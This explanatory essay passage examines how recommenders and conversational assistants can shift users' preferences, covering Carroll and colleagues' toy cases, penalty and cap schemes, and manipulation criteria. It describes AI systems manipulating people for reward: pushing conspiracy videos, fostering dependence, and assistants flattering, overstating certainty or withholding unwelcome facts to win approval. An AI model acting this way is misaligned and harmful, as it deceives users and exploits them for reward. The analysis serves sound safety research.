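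Real-time reward can even override a ranking on which both frames of mind agree. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the person scores doing nothing at 5 and an influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. She would rather be left alone in either frame of mind, by the same 5 points. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Plan | Real-time reward | Original frame of mind | Influenced frame of mind |
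|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| Influence twice, then do nothing | 45 | 5 | 65 |

The second plan has the highest real-time reward because it moves her to a frame of mind in which she scores everything 20 points higher. If the scores measured happiness on a common scale, this would count in the plan's favour, and a friend might want to cheer her up against her wishes. If they express what she wants, there is no reason to choose the plan. Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect her unanimous judgment, since her scores should already reflect any comparison between the two frames of mind. This argument is convincing for scores that come from asking people what a system should do, but less so for a meter that records how they feel.

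### Diana on the couch

In the second story, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana scores doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired in future, although she knows she won't want it then.

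Diana's story has the same numbers as Bob's and the same rules for moving between frames of mind. Over three steps, nudging has a real-time reward of 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Tired Diana scores nudging at −300 and doing nothing at 30, while energised Diana scores them at 300 and −300. Yet many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to get Diana off the couch, because they think her energised self represents her better than her tired one.

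Carroll and colleagues suppose that natural Bob and energised Diana are the right judges. The two stories have the same scores and transitions, so a rule that uses only those must pick the same plan in both, and that plan will be wrong in one of them. No such rule can therefore work for a system that might face either case. They conclude that the mathematical structure may not reveal which frame of mind should judge, even if there is a correct answer.

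An interviewer could tell the swimmer and Bob apart by collecting their ratings. Bob and Diana share all eight ratings, so more questions of the same kind would not distinguish them. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues don't think their case is weakened by treating every reward function as known, though in practice engineers would have to learn them. The disagreement remains even with perfect knowledge of what each version of Bob and Diana would say.

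How much the argument proves depends on its assumption about who the right judges are, and the intuition about Diana is weaker than the one about Bob. In their own table of verdicts, Carroll and colleagues mark influencing Bob as undesirable, nudging Diana as hard to assess, and leaving her alone as roughly acceptable. She may have good reason not to want to be bothered. A reader who thinks the trainer should leave her alone can apply the same rule to both stories.

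Another reply is that the model is incomplete. Perhaps the videos are false, or Diana hired the trainer last week for exactly this purpose, and a proper description would include such facts. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result relies partly on what the model leaves out, but they doubt that engineers could list everything relevant and get people to express it in scores. An engineer can write a separate rule for each of two toy examples, but on a social network any choice of content may affect a person's hobbies, travel plans or politics, and the engineer would need a rule for every such effect.

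This is a sensible point about engineering, and facts outside the scores could still settle the matter. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) looks for such facts in the reasons people's moral judgments shift over time. It argues that an AI system should ideally follow "legitimate" changes and might ignore "illegitimate" ones, and it treats a judgment as more authoritative if the person deliberated over all the information. Bob's new beliefs would probably fail that test. Diana's case is harder to classify, because a workout changes her mood without giving her anything to deliberate about.

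### Putting the frame of mind into the state

An engineer could give the standard reply here too, which is to include Bob's frame of mind in the state. One fixed reward function R(θ, a) then covers both frames of mind, with R(natural, videos) = −100, R(influenced, videos) = 100, and so on. This is the fixed-preference reading in engineering terms, and if it works, dynamic rewards are an unnecessary complication.

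Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports much of this. Let U be any rule that assigns a number to each complete record of states, frames of mind and actions. Then there is an ordinary decision process with one unchanging reward function whose optimal policies are exactly those that are optimal under U. In the proof, each new state contains the entire record so far, and the reward is 0 at every step except the last, when the system receives U of the complete record. The total reward for any record is therefore its U value, so the optimal policies are the same. For some rules, the state can contain less than the full record. For real-time reward, it is enough to add the current θ to the original state and give a reward of R_θ at each step.

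But the theorem holds for every U. Suppose the system has shown Bob the videos three times. The final payment is 100 if U is real-time reward, −300 if U uses natural Bob's scores throughout, and 300 if it uses influenced Bob's. All three rules give ordinary decision processes with Bob's frame of mind in the state. The best policy is to show the videos under the first and third rules and to do nothing under the second. The engineer had already chosen among these rules when she put R(influenced, videos) = 100 in her table, because she used influenced Bob's score for that entry and natural Bob's would have been −100. Carroll and colleagues add that even her choice of θ is arbitrary, because a step that changes Bob's mind begins in one frame of mind and ends in another.

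This refutes the claim that a larger state solves the problem. The engineer could still argue that Bob may have his own ranking of whole sequences, which the system could discover and use to choose U even if the mathematics does not determine it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have such a "true reward function", and argue that engineers could not obtain it even if it existed, because feedback is biased and nobody can put a person in the ideal conditions for giving it. Their practical argument is strong, but it does not show that no such ranking exists.

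The answer differs from person to person. The swimmer gives each step the same score before and after she acquires the habit. Three swims total 100 whether we use her scores at the start, at the end or at each moment, so the engineer can safely include her habit in the state. The same is true of a listener who, whether rested or bored, gives the same ratings for how much she would enjoy a song in each condition.

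Bob's real-time rewards don't represent a fixed preference over sequences. Of the eight possible three-step plans, showing the videos throughout has the highest real-time reward, at 100, and never showing them has the second highest, at 30. But natural Bob ranks showing them throughout last, and influenced Bob ranks never showing them last, so he holds the real-time ranking in neither frame of mind. He might have a considered view that takes priority over both, but he would have to give it while in one of them. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Derek Parfit for this difficulty. Parfit rejected the idea that a person could judge her life from no particular time, because people make every evaluation at some moment.

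### Choosing a judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which answers the question of who should judge in a different way. For Bob, starting in his natural frame of mind and with three steps to go, four of them have these results:

| Who scores the steps | Best plan | Total for that plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | Show the videos | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the start | Do nothing | 30 |
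| Bob as he is at the end | Show the videos | 300 |
| Every Bob, each comparing the plan with doing nothing | Do nothing | No single total |

In Diana's story, "nudge" replaces "show the videos". For anyone who wants to protect Bob and nudge Diana, each row gives the wrong answer in one of the two stories.

People judge at the end because they often understand their wants better by then, but a system that can influence their preferences can also influence that judgment. Even with a single step, showing Bob the videos earns 100 from influenced Bob, while doing nothing earns 10 from natural Bob. Under real-time reward, it took three steps for influencing him to earn more than doing nothing. Paul and Sunstein proposed a similar standard for nudges: a nudge is legitimate if people are better off afterwards as judged by themselves. Influenced Bob would approve of what happened to him, by 300 to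 −300. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that such approval can mislead if the nudge manipulated the person's preferences, and he suggested that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Neither Bob's treatment nor Diana's meets this stricter standard.

Judging by the initial frame of mind protects Bob only because he starts out natural. If he starts out influenced, the best plan is to keep showing him the videos. If he then lost interest in conspiracies on his own, the best plan would be to convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him periodically what he wants may not help, since influenced Bob would say he wants the videos. Similarly, the trainer leaves Diana on the couch permanently if she starts out tired.

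A system that ignores changes in a person's preferences can still have a reason to cause them, as a story that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet he hates it, and scores every further step at −10. If only the ambitious Derek's scores count, the assistant should talk him into becoming a poet and keep him one. His preferences change because the old ones were satisfied. Carroll and colleagues judge this outcome undesirable, though someone who ranks achievement above contentment might side with the younger Derek, who knew he would be unhappy.

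The last row of the table is the paper's own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every frame of mind the person could reach. Among such policies, the system picks one that it cannot improve for one frame of mind without making it worse for another. The method compares scores only within a frame of mind, so it never adds points from different scales, and subtracting 100 from influenced Bob's scores doesn't change the result. Under natural Bob's scores, each showing of the videos is 110 points worse than doing nothing, so no plan that includes them qualifies. That leaves only inaction for Bob, and for Diana too, since her numbers are the same.

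The proposal does better for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to take up either career. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every possible future Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The proposal therefore allows persuasion toward either career, without choosing between them.

The rule can also exclude an option because of the preferences of someone who might never exist. Suppose the system could show Bob a documentary on how to check sources, which leaves him natural. Natural Bob scores it at 20 per step, and influenced Bob scores it at −150. Over three steps, natural Bob prefers the documentary to doing nothing by 60 to 30, while influenced Bob prefers doing nothing by −300 to −450. The rule excludes the documentary because influenced Bob objects, even though he will exist only if the system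 shows the conspiracy videos.

This rule gives doing nothing special status, since influenced Bob scores it at −300 and still has to accept it. Another of the eight objectives is even stricter about inaction. It maximises real-time reward but forbids any departure from how the person's frame of mind would have developed without the system, which again leaves Bob and Diana as they are. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) allows some change. It compares a policy with a baseline, which may be minimal intervention, and limits both the total shift in a person's preferences and the shift in any single step. But under the same baseline and limits, Diana's trainer could do exactly as much as Bob's video service, because their scores change by the same amounts.

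Pettigrew has also proposed that people who face a choice that will change them should use a weighted average of the utilities of their different selves. Each showing of the videos is 110 worse by natural Bob's utilities and 200 better by influenced Bob's, so the average is higher with the videos if influenced Bob's weight is above 110/310, or about 0.35. The average requires both selves' utilities to be on a common scale, as real-time reward does. Carroll and colleagues think the proposal makes significant progress, but they worry that people who reconsider the weights at each decision could end up with inconsistent plans. Influenced Bob would have good reason to increase his own weight. Someone who wants to protect Bob and nudge Diana has to give influenced Bob a weight below 0.35 and energised Diana a weight above it, and can justify the difference only by how each of them came to feel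 that way.

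## Judging manipulation in recommender systems

An engineer can rarely tell from a log how a person's preferences formed. It may be easier to estimate how far a recommender moves people's preferences from what they would otherwise have been. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, did this for simulated users, and then trained a recommender to keep the shift small. They were worried about systems trained for long-term engagement, which gain by moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, for example because more content exists for them.

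### Estimating a shift and penalising it

In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, so an item scores 1 if it matches the user's preference exactly and −1 if it is the opposite. At each step the recommender shows a mix of items and the user picks one, usually close to her preference. Her preference then moves towards one she expects to bring her more engagement, given what she has been shown. All users start near 130 degrees. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues designed the simulation so that users' choices are more predictable near 80 degrees and most predictable near 270. A recommender gets more engagement from predictable users, so it can increase engagement by moving their preferences to 270 degrees.

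The estimation method uses only the items shown and the items picked, which a real platform would have. A neural network takes a user's history and gives a probability for each preference the user might now hold. The method assumes a known formula for how people choose and uses it to convert these into probabilities for the user's next pick. Training adjusts the network until the predicted probabilities fit the picks in 7,500 recorded histories. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the engineer runs it against the network, which simulates a pick. The recommender responds with new items, and the cycle repeats over many runs.

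Carroll, Dragan and colleagues concede that a person's choices may not be enough to identify her preferences, because different preferences can lead to the same choices. In their simulation, their preference estimates were nearly as good as those of a method that was given exactly how preferences change. They use "preferences" to mean whatever drives a person's choices at the moment, and note that this leaves out her long-term preferences.

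They compared the estimated preferences with two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and an estimate of how her preferences would have changed without the system. Ideally, the second baseline would show how preferences change in someone who can see all the content and fully control how her preferences develop. Nobody can observe such a person, so they used the preferences the same user would develop if the recommender showed items at random.

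Let x(t) be the item she picks, u(t) her preference at the time and v(t) her preference under a baseline. The measure of the shift is

D = Σ [x(t)·u(t) − x(t)·v(t)],

which is how much more she values her picks now than she would have valued the same items under the baseline. Training subtracts a multiple of D for each baseline from total engagement. If both multiples are one third, the score for each pick is the average of its value under her current preferences, her initial ones and those she would have had with a random feed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues gave the three values equal weight in this way.

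They compared short-sighted systems, which maximise the score of the next step, with long-sighted ones, which maximise the total. The table gives the total value of the chosen items under each set of preferences, averaged over 1,000 simulated users:

| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences with a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
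| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-sighted system got the most engagement by moving users to one part of the circle, where they picked items they would originally have valued at about zero. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. The penalised system's high sum is weak evidence in its favour, because the system was trained to maximise that sum. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also chose a setting in which a long-sighted system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they say real settings may differ.

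A company would have to train and test its recommender on the learned model of its users. When Carroll, Dragan and colleagues did this, the penalised system had a true sum of 15.52, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two systems correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value.

### From penalties to caps

In 2023 Carroll, Chan and colleagues questioned the no-recommender baseline in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, because the absence of a recommender could mean a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. They also pointed out that people left to themselves may become more polarised, so a system that follows their natural path is not neutral.

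The 2024 paper on Bob and Diana defines influence against an inaction baseline: a system influences a person if the probabilities of her future frames of mind differ from what they would be if the system did nothing. This avoids having to choose a substitute feed, but it assumes that doing nothing is an option. Carroll and colleagues also found that scoring items by the preferences a person would have had under inaction does not prevent harmful influence. Derek would keep his ambition to be a poet if left alone, so an assistant scored by that ambition would still talk him into a life he comes to hate.

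In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran replaced the penalty with caps. Let θ(t) be the person's preferences at time t, and let d be a measure of distance. The gap between a system and its baseline is

Δ(t) = d(average θ(t) with the system, average θ(t) with the baseline).

The sum of the gaps must not exceed a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a limit δ. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary with the setting, so that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They present the scheme as a sketch and do not specify the distance, the baseline or either limit.

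δ is meant to control how fast preferences change, but the formula limits how far preferences are from the baseline at each moment. A gap just below δ satisfies the limit even if it opens overnight, while a larger gap violates it even if it takes ten years to develop. The formula also compares averages, so if a system is equally likely to push a person to either of two opposite extremes, the average may not move.

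### What the measures make of a tired listener

On the preference-change reading, a listener who has just heard song A and now wants song B has changed her preferences. Suppose that she values A and B at 3 each when rested, and that satiation follows the earlier rule, with half of it carrying over. After one play of A she values A at 2.5 and B at 3, a shift of 0.5. The table adds up such shifts at the start of each of four rounds, first against a baseline of no music and then against songs picked at random:

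| Playlist | Total reward | Shift from no music | Shift from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 9.875 | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| AABB | 11 | 2.125 | 1.375 |
| ABAB | 11.5 | 2.125 | 1.125 |

Measured against a baseline of no music, all playlists of the same length have the same shift, because the sum of the two songs' satiation levels halves each round and rises by a half whichever song is played. A budget of 2 would therefore forbid every four-song playlist, and a budget of 2.2 would allow them all, including one that repeats a single song. The random baseline works better here because random picks also mix the songs, so a varied playlist stays close to it.

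The 2022 measure has the opposite fault. It subtracts the baseline value from the current value, so a bored listener's shift is negative, and subtracting it as a penalty raises the score. In the earlier example, with a favourite song F worth 3.875 and another song A worth 3, the best playlist was FFAF, with a total reward of 13.75 against 13.375 for FFFF. If the system gives equal weight to the songs' value under her initial preferences, FFAF gains 14.625 and FFFF gains 15.5, so FFFF wins by 28.875 to 28.375. The term meant to protect her preferences therefore removes the break from F that she would have enjoyed.

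On the fixed-preference reading, the listener's ranking of playlists never moves, so every playlist has a shift of zero. That is the right answer for her, but the measure gives the same answer for a service that makes people dependent on it. Consider a video feed that is worth 2 to a viewer every evening. An evening without it is worth 2.5 at first and loses 1 each time she has used the feed. The feed starts playing by itself on the first evening, and she continues from there:

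| Evening | With the feed | Without the feed | Advantage of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | −1.5 | 3.5 |

If the company measures value by what she would pay for each evening's access, it will conclude that she values the service more and more. Her payments for evenings two to five alone could total 7, which is 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 3.5 minus the 1 she might save by holding out for a lower price on two of those evenings.

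At full value, the four evenings are worth 8, yet the feed never improved. Five evenings with it are worth 10, and five evenings without it would have been worth 12.5. Ruan (2026) makes the general point in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. A measure of shifting preferences can't detect this if her ranking of whole weeks was fixed.

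### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe manipulation by four properties, none of which is the size of a preference shift. One is whether the system has an incentive to change a person, meaning that doing so would increase its reward in training. Engineers can check for this incentive before anyone uses the system by drawing a causal diagram. If a path runs from the system's choices to its reward through the person's state of mind, the incentive exists. Removing it may stop manipulative behaviour from developing.

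The same test would also count good teaching as manipulation. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without one. The playlist system has an incentive to wait before replaying a song, because its reward depends on the listener's satiation. An incentive is therefore not sufficient for manipulation, and it is not necessary either, since an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance.

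Requiring intent separates systematic behaviour from accidents. Without this requirement, a system that showed someone a harmful series once, while trying options at random, would count as manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning how the behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness, and they hold designers responsible either way. One possible test for intent is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence.

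But intent can be absent where people most need protection. Suppose a company repeatedly retrains a recommender that optimizes only for the next click, and keeps whichever version holds users longest. Over the years, this can select for versions that make people dependent, a possibility that Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise themselves. A test of the model's intent alone would clear every version, so the test would also have to cover the company's selection process.

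Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. It matters because she can't consent to influence she doesn't know about, or easily resist it. On this account, someone who knows about the influence is persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. The guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' crisps example is neither persuaded nor coerced. He knows that he will keep eating, but he isn't persuaded, because he would rather the host took the bowl away, and he isn't coerced, because he is free to leave.

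Covertness is also too broad a test for manipulation. Few listeners understand how a playlist system works, so its harmless choices are covert too. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that it can backfire. A study's measure of manipulation can also differ from its definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a chatbot study, defines manipulation by a hidden objective but measures it by how far users' beliefs move.

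Manipulation matters because it can harm people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. By the feed viewer's fixed ranking, the feed harmed her by 2.5 points. But influence can bypass a person's judgment and still benefit people. If a form makes organ donation the default, many more people register, largely because changing the default takes effort. Some would call this manipulation without harm, while others would say that bypassing people's judgment is itself the harm. Whether someone was harmed also depends on whose preferences are used to judge, and natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree about the conspiracy videos.

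### Approval afterwards, and approval before and after

Another approach lets the person judge. In their 2008 book on nudges, Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, support this standard on the grounds that it respects people's judgments and may promote their welfare, since they are in a special position to know whether a choice made them better off.

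Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates three kinds of case. In some, a nudge helps people act on clear preferences they already have, as when a search finds the film a viewer had in mind. In others, a nudge helps people overcome a self-control problem, which many of the phone users had. In the difficult cases, people would be content with either of two outcomes, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they judge it. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose employer or insurer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If she would have been just as content with a more expensive plan, her approval doesn't show which plan to choose for her.

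According to Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, Paul and Sunstein (2019) raised a more serious problem. When a choice changes a person's values, she may approve of the nudge only because it changed them, just as Bob, once influenced, approves of the videos. Kanwal and Tran's constraints include a version of approval afterwards, but they also require that factual errors that shape a person's preferences not grow on average. If the conspiracy videos make false claims, this rule would exclude them and still allow Diana's workout. It covers only factual errors, so it could not settle a case in which the videos changed Bob's moral views.

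Pettigrew's alternative test draws on his proposal to average the utilities of a person's different selves, which requires a common scale for them. Requiring the person's approval both before and after the change needs no common scale, and is stricter than requiring it only afterwards. Asking beforehand prevents a system from manufacturing all the approval it needs, while asking afterwards protects people who did not know what they were agreeing to. For a recommender, Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. They note that platforms have a conflict of interest here, and that people may express some wishes a company should not respect.

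The stricter test rejects some good changes, such as the string quartets that the beginner would have blocked. Its result also depends on how the system divides up the change. The jazz listener refused to go straight from two hours a week to six, but accepted going to three hours and then to six. At each step, she prefers the new week once she is used to it. A recommender therefore passes the test if it asks about each step, but fails if it asks about the whole change. Kanwal and Tran's limit on single gaps does not solve this because it concerns distance from the baseline, not what she has agreed to.

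For people with adaptive preferences in von Weizsäcker's sense, the second question adds nothing, since they still prefer the new week once they are used to it. It matters for people like Derek, who wants to be a poet until he becomes one. Asking it can also reveal a mistaken forecast, like that of the shopper who bought too much vanilla yogurt.

### Where the reading decides

A company could use whichever reading suits it, as the feed viewer example shows. On the fixed-preference reading, the feed harmed the viewer by 2.5 points but did not shift her preferences. On the preference-change reading, it shifted them, but the harm is disputable, because on the fifth evening she values the feed at 2 and an evening without it at −1.5, and may be glad to have it. The company could claim fixed preferences when a regulator measures shifts, and changed preferences when the regulator asks about harm.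 A regulator can prevent this by requiring the company to use one reading for both tests.

How to interpret a person's approval of a recommender system also depends on whether her preferences are fixed or changing. If she keeps one ranking throughout and knows how the system will affect her, her answers before and after using it must agree about anything the ranking covers. Differing answers then suggest that she mispredicted the system's effects, a mistake that better information could correct. If her preferences changed, both answers may be well informed, and someone has to decide which one counts.

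Incentive and intent concern how the system works, so they do not depend on whether we read the viewer's preferences as changing or fixed. The system's choices affect its reward through the viewer's habit, whether we call that habit a new preference or part of her circumstances. Covertness depends on what she knows, so it does not depend on the reading either. Deception is also wrong on either reading. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to stop a traveller from flying and tells her only about recent plane crashes, all of them real. If a travel site did this to sell train tickets, she would choose the train because she overestimated the danger, and we could object to that without knowing whether her preferences had changed.

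These judgments are harder for outsiders to make. A researcher can ask users what they approve of, but she can't identify a system's incentives without knowing how the company trained it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that outsiders could rarely get this information, and that companies had reason to withhold it because a proven case of manipulation would damage them. Asking users whether a system influenced them is a poor substitute, since the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

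A system that works around a limit the user set and still wants also acts wrongly on either reading. The case is harder to judge when she asks to remove the limit. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. If she still has her original ranking, and it covers times when she is tempted, the assistant should refuse. If she has changed her mind, refusing holds her to a preference she no longer has. And if the assistant soothed her worries about her health in the meantime, because satisfied users earned it more reward, it partly caused her new request.

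## Which bandit conclusions hold for conversational assistants

Alice's assistant soothed her health worries because its training rewarded it for satisfied users. Conversational assistants commonly learn from approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, and then train the assistant to write replies that the model scores highly.

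Carroll and colleagues point out that this is a bandit problem if we count each reply as one pick. The arms are all the replies the assistant could write, and the reward is the predicted approval. Before choosing, the assistant sees the user's message and the conversation so far. Standard training maximises only the reward of the next reply, regardless of its effect on the rest of the conversation. The assistant therefore picks the reply with the highest predicted approval at each turn, like the greedy policy in the playlist example.

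The same training looks different if we count each word as a step. The judge rates the whole reply in the frame of mind it has left her in, much as Bob would rate the videos after watching them. A reply can then earn a high score by flattering her, sounding more certain than it should or leaving out unwelcome facts. Carroll and colleagues admit that this view stretches the idea of changing preferences and assumes judges start every comparison in the same frame of mind. Still, it explains how a system that never plans beyond one reply can influence people.

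Other ways of collecting feedback put a different version of the person in charge:

| Feedback | What training maximises | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| People rate single replies | The score of the next reply | The person as she is now |
| The user rates every reply as she goes | The sum over the conversation | The person as she is at each turn |
| The user rates the whole conversation | The closing verdict | The person as she is at the end |
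| Engineers learn what she wants at the start | The sum over long simulated conversations | The person as she was at the start |

These matches are approximate and assume that the system can tell which frame of mind a person is in, that people in the same frame of mind change in the same ways, and that training covers enough different people. If these assumptions fail, the reward model blends the scores of many people in many frames of mind. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) gives an example in which 60 percent of judges like direct answers and 40 percent like careful qualifications. A model trained on the average favours directness and serves the minority badly. The judges are also often paid strangers who read other people's conversations, so training directly rewards influence over the judges and only indirectly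 rewards influence over users.

An engineer who knows the playlist might want to carry five conclusions over to an assistant:

| Conclusion from simple bandits | Condition it depends on | For an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead beats picking the best of the moment | One ranking scores every step | Holds for total reward, but may not hold for the user's good |
| Variety pays when options are alike | Interchangeable options that tire with use | Holds for style, seldom for content |
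| A few numbers with fixed dynamics sum up the past | The same pick always works the same way | Holds at best for narrow effects such as boredom |
| The reward measures enjoyment, and the system cannot act on the measurement | The rating reports a value that is there anyway | Fails |
| The person only consumes | She cannot answer back | Fails, with good and bad results |

### How far ahead to plan

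In the playlist with a favourite song, planning one round further ahead gained the listener 0.375 points. The total was her own judgment of the evening, so a higher total meant a better evening for her. An assistant that plans ahead also gets a higher total, but it may do so partly by changing the person who gives the scores.

Researchers have disagreed about whether a longer planning horizon (the number of steps over which a system adds up its reward) makes harmful influence more likely. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system that plans fewer than N steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes N steps, whether for teaching a difficult concept or for manipulating someone. It also gives later gains in reward more time to make up for an initial loss, as when turning Bob into a conspiracy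 theorist became worthwhile at the third step. And it can include later losses in the total, which makes some kinds of influence less worthwhile.

All three effects appear in one of their examples. Influencing a person takes two steps, which she scores at −10 each. She then scores the following steps at 9, 8, 7 and so on, one point less each time. If the system leaves her alone, she scores every step at 1. A system that plans only one step can't complete the influence, and for longer plans the totals are:

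| Steps planned | With influence | Without influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

In one example, influencing the person is the best plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. An engineer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive to influence the person and might wrongly conclude that there was none in between. In another example, influence is the best plan for every odd number of steps and for no even number, so the answer keeps alternating however long the horizon is.

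Their theorem identifies cases in which the answer does settle. It assumes that a person has two possible frames of mind, that the outcome of each action is certain, and that she can never return to the first frame of mind once influence has moved her to the second. If some policy earns a higher average real-time reward per step after the influence than any policy could earn without it, then every optimal plan includes the influence when the horizon is long enough. This is because any reward lost in changing her is lost only once, while the gain keeps accumulating.

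Even a small gain per reply can make up for the ratings lost while influencing a user. If a user would rate replies at 5 on average without the influence and 5.1 with it, and bringing about the change lowers their total ratings by 20 points, the gain offsets that loss after 200 replies. Someone who sends ten messages a day would reach that point in 20 days.

The theorem does not show that the influence is bad, since it applies equally to a tutor who gives a student twenty dull lessons, after which she permanently enjoys mathematics. It doesn't strictly apply to Bob, who returns to his natural frame of mind as soon as the videos stop, although the arithmetic is similar. Because it compares average scores from two frames of mind, it also assumes that they share a common scale, the same assumption that made real-time reward doubtful in Bob's case.

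Shortening the planning horizon does not reliably prevent unwanted influence, because some influence raises the reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a higher score now but leaves the user disillusioned. Suppose a trusting reader scores an honest headline at 5 and clickbait at 8, but scores everything at 2 after seeing clickbait. A system that plans one step shows her clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait totals 12 and three honest headlines total 15, but the best plan is two honest headlines followed by clickbait, for 18. The clickbait comes last because no later scores in the plan depend on her trust. If the system instead makes a new three-step plan after every headline, it never shows clickbait, because each new plan starts with an honest headline.

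According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test succeeded. They add that a longer horizon could also let a system discover how to make users addicted, and that nobody yet knows how often real recommenders find such strategies. An assistant's flattery resembles clickbait if users eventually see through it and trust the assistant less. In that case a longer horizon discourages flattery, but if users grow fond of it, a longer horizon increases the reward for it.

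It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a company picks each recommendation separately but scores it by how long the user then stays. It shows the items with the highest predicted scores, records what happens, updates the predictions and repeats. How long the user stays depends on what the system shows next, so each round of training improves the first choice in light of better later ones. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions become accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that planning over the whole visit would produce. Real predictions are imperfect and users change, so the result may be only roughly true in practice. The same would apply to an assistant trained one reply at a time if its makers scored each reply by whether the user came back the following week.

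### Boredom, attachment and a short memory

Rotating the songs in the playlist was optimal because they were identical and satiation with each one wore off with rest. An assistant's replies are seldom interchangeable. Someone who asks twice for the dose of a medicine wants the same answer both times, and rotating the answers would be dangerous. Satiation is more plausible for style, such as a joke or stock phrase repeated in every reply.

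Less enjoyment also does not always mean that a user needs a break. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a four-week study in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. The chatbot's appeal declined over time, while the distress people felt at the thought of separation rose by 1.92 percentage points a week across all conditions. This distress rose faster the more the chatbot sought a relationship. Attachment was highest when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking.

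Falling enjoyment with rising attachment is the pattern of tolerance and reinforcement that Becker and Murphy described in harmful addiction, where a break is hardest to bear. But the pattern also has an innocent explanation, since the study points out that excitement naturally fades in long human relationships while healthy attachment deepens. The study measured feelings, so it can't show whether a user's ranking of a month with the chatbot against a month without it had changed.

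An earlier trial casts doubt on whether a single stock of past use could sum up these effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the user.

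People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it, after adjusting for where they started. Among people who used it equally long, those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. Both voices were associated with less dependence than text, though the difference disappeared with heavy use. The number that summarizes the past would therefore have to depend on what people talked about and whether they used voice or text, as well as how long they spent.

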